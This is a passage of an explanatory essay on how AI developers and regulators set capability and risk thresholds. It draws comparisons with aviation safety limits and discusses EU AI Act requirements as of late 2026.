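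Each tripwire also needs a *limit evaluation*, which is the hardest relevant test that anyone could realistically run. For biological weapons, evaluators might check whether the model can guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. Karnofsky calls such a test "tightly coupled" to the tripwire capability. Here the phrase describes the link between a test and an ability rather than between a hazard and a harm. A perfect test of a model's ability to attack hospitals would be tightly coupled in Karnofsky's sense, even though the ability is only loosely coupled to any patient's death.

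Limit evaluations are expensive, but they help developers design cheaper tests. If passing a limit evaluation requires answering certain laboratory questions, a model that can't answer them would fail it. A model that can answer them might still fail the limit evaluation, so passing the cheaper test proves much less. If the model passes the limit evaluation too, no remaining practical test could show that it is safe, so Karnofsky argues that developers should assume it may well have the dangerous capability and act accordingly.

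In 2024, Karnofsky could say that easy tests were enough for the models of the day. Easy tests are no longer enough in computer security, where the best models have broken into AISI's hardest simulated network. In biology, the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was close to a limit evaluation. A developer that needed an answer before each release would have to run such trials much faster or rely on less demanding tests.

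### Risk thresholds

Some people prefer risk thresholds because decisions are about harm. A risk threshold might state that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues explain that this puts different dangers in the same units, so a company can avoid spending heavily on a small biological risk while neglecting a larger cyber risk. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. Because the limit applies to the result, the company can choose the cheapest safeguards that meet it.

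The main objection is that the estimates are too unreliable. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check the figures, or require separate assessors for separate steps so that no single assessor can easily skew the total.

Choosing the baseline is also difficult. If a model adds to an existing danger, such as cybercrime, it usually makes sense to limit the increase it causes. But if every developer treats its competitors' models as part of the baseline, each can call its own contribution small while the total risk keeps growing.

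Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two kinds of threshold. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable, then models how different levels of capability could lead to harm, and sets the capability threshold where the risk would become too high without more safeguards. Suppose a regulator decides that no model may add more than 0.001 to the yearly probability of a cyberattack on hospitals that kills at least 20 people. With invented estimates, and safeguards that cut the risk by nine tenths, the calculation might look like this.

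| What the model can do | Added yearly probability without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Explain published flaws | 0.00005 | 0.000005 |
| Adapt published attacks | 0.0006 | 0.00006 |
| Find unknown flaws | 0.004 | 0.0004 |

Only the third level, finding unknown flaws, exceeds the limit, so it becomes the capability threshold. The safeguards bring the risk back below 0.001. Staff can then test each model for this ability without estimating the risk again.

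But the estimates are still uncertain. If they are all ten times too low, a model that only adapts published attacks adds 0.006, and a model at the third level adds 0.004 even with the safeguards. The company would have set its threshold one level too high and chosen safeguards that were too weak, yet the threshold would look just as precise. Koessler and colleagues accept this problem, so they want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds but not determine them.

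This still seems better than choosing capability thresholds without any estimate. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company that ignores likelihood can set its threshold too strictly, for example when potential attackers can't access the model. With an explicit estimate, critics can at least see which assumption to dispute.

### Why aviation can use numerical limits

US aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours seems to show that risk thresholds work. At that rate, a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year would have one such failure every hundred years on average. Nobody could demonstrate that an aircraft meets the limit by flying it, because 95 per cent confidence would require about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one plane.

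Engineers have to calculate the chance of a combined failure from the failure rates of the individual systems. If an aircraft has three independent systems and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is 0.001^3, or one in a billion. Engineers can test each system enough to measure its failure rate, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that the systems fail independently.

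That assumption can fail in aviation too. The *STPA Handbook* describes aircraft batteries whose manufacturer expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. A separate system should have cleared the smoke from one of them, but the malfunction also cut power to that system's valves. Aviation's numerical limit doesn't prevent such mistakes, which is one reason to keep pass-or-fail requirements such as the engine test alongside it.

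An AI developer can't build up a number in the same way, because it has no list of a model's parts with a measured failure rate for each. Khlaaf points out that aviation regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements, not a generic vehicle for every purpose. A numerical limit is likewise much easier to apply to an AI valve controller in one plant than to a model that millions of people use for different things.

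The number of possible harms also matters. US regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which is roughly the sum. An open-ended list of harms has no such sum, so a developer could keep every known pathway below its limit and still exceed any sensible total.

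Experience doesn't lead everyone to the same limit either. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a British threshold of 1 in a million per year for transporting dangerous substances and a Swiss threshold of 1 in 100 billion per year for fixed installations and tunnels, which is 100,000 times as strict. So a regulator setting a limit for AI couldn't simply copy one from another industry. It would have to decide how much harm the benefits of AI justify, and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor.

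### Starting from the use or from the harm

Khlaaf would first set operating limits on who uses the system, whose data it handles, how people connect to it and what it could damage, then assess each intended use separately. These limits also make the hazard more tightly coupled, because a model that can only scan a hospital's own network can lead to fewer harms. If assessors can change the coupling by changing the system, they shouldn't treat coupling as a fixed property that determines the method.

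These limits help only where somebody can enforce them, and developers do not yet routinely write them down. Ziosi and colleagues note that some documents published with AI models try to set out the models' intended uses and limitations, but that developers have adopted the practice unevenly.

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute takes a sociotechnical view, in which harm comes from people, organisations and technology acting together. Its contributors criticise if-then approaches, including Karnofsky's, for naming a hazard first and then looking for ways it could cause harm. They would start with the harm and look for the best place to prevent it, which might be a company's procedures or professional training rather than the model.

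One of their examples is Hurricane Katrina. After a levee broke and flooded New Orleans, the authorities spent $14.5 billion on flood defences. But weak public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths, and better levees alone wouldn't fix those problems. In the hospital attack, working backups might save more patients than another filter on the AI model, and they would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

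This is a good argument for familiar harms, since the people closest to them often know how to prevent them. It is less helpful for a harm that has never happened, such as an epidemic from a virus that an AI model helped to design, because there are no cases to learn from and few local measures would be enough. The argument also doesn't make hazard reduction pointless, since a stronger levee can keep out a lot of water even though it can't repair public services. A sensible assessor would search from both ends, as Wisakanto and colleagues do with forward and backward chaining, and spend money where it prevents the most harm.

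### What the rules require in late 2026

The largest AI companies still rely mainly on capability thresholds. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (October 2026) argues that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set out what developers must do as capability rises but hardly address who else may obtain that capability. This gap is serious for a loosely coupled hazard, because a student and a criminal gang differ greatly in how close they are to causing harm with the same model.

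The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. This threshold resembles the threshold quantity for ammonia, but it is less closely linked to harm because computing power only roughly predicts what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues think such thresholds are useful for choosing which models to examine but not for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

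After that first step, the European rules come closer to risk assessment. Under the Act, measures for managing systemic risk should reflect its severity and probability, and the Code of Practice calls on developers who sign it to model how systemic risks could lead to harm. An assessor following the Code therefore has to consider the steps between the capability and the harm. But requiring developers to model risk doesn't set a numerical limit like aviation's, so two developers with similar estimates could still disagree about what is acceptable.

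Companies could narrow this gap without waiting for reliable estimates. They could publish, next to each capability threshold, the probability and severity of harm they expect at that level, with and without safeguards, and the assumptions behind those figures. The first figures would probably be poor, but a hospital's security staff could point out that a company had assumed working backups, and a regulator could ask why one company accepted ten times as much risk as another.
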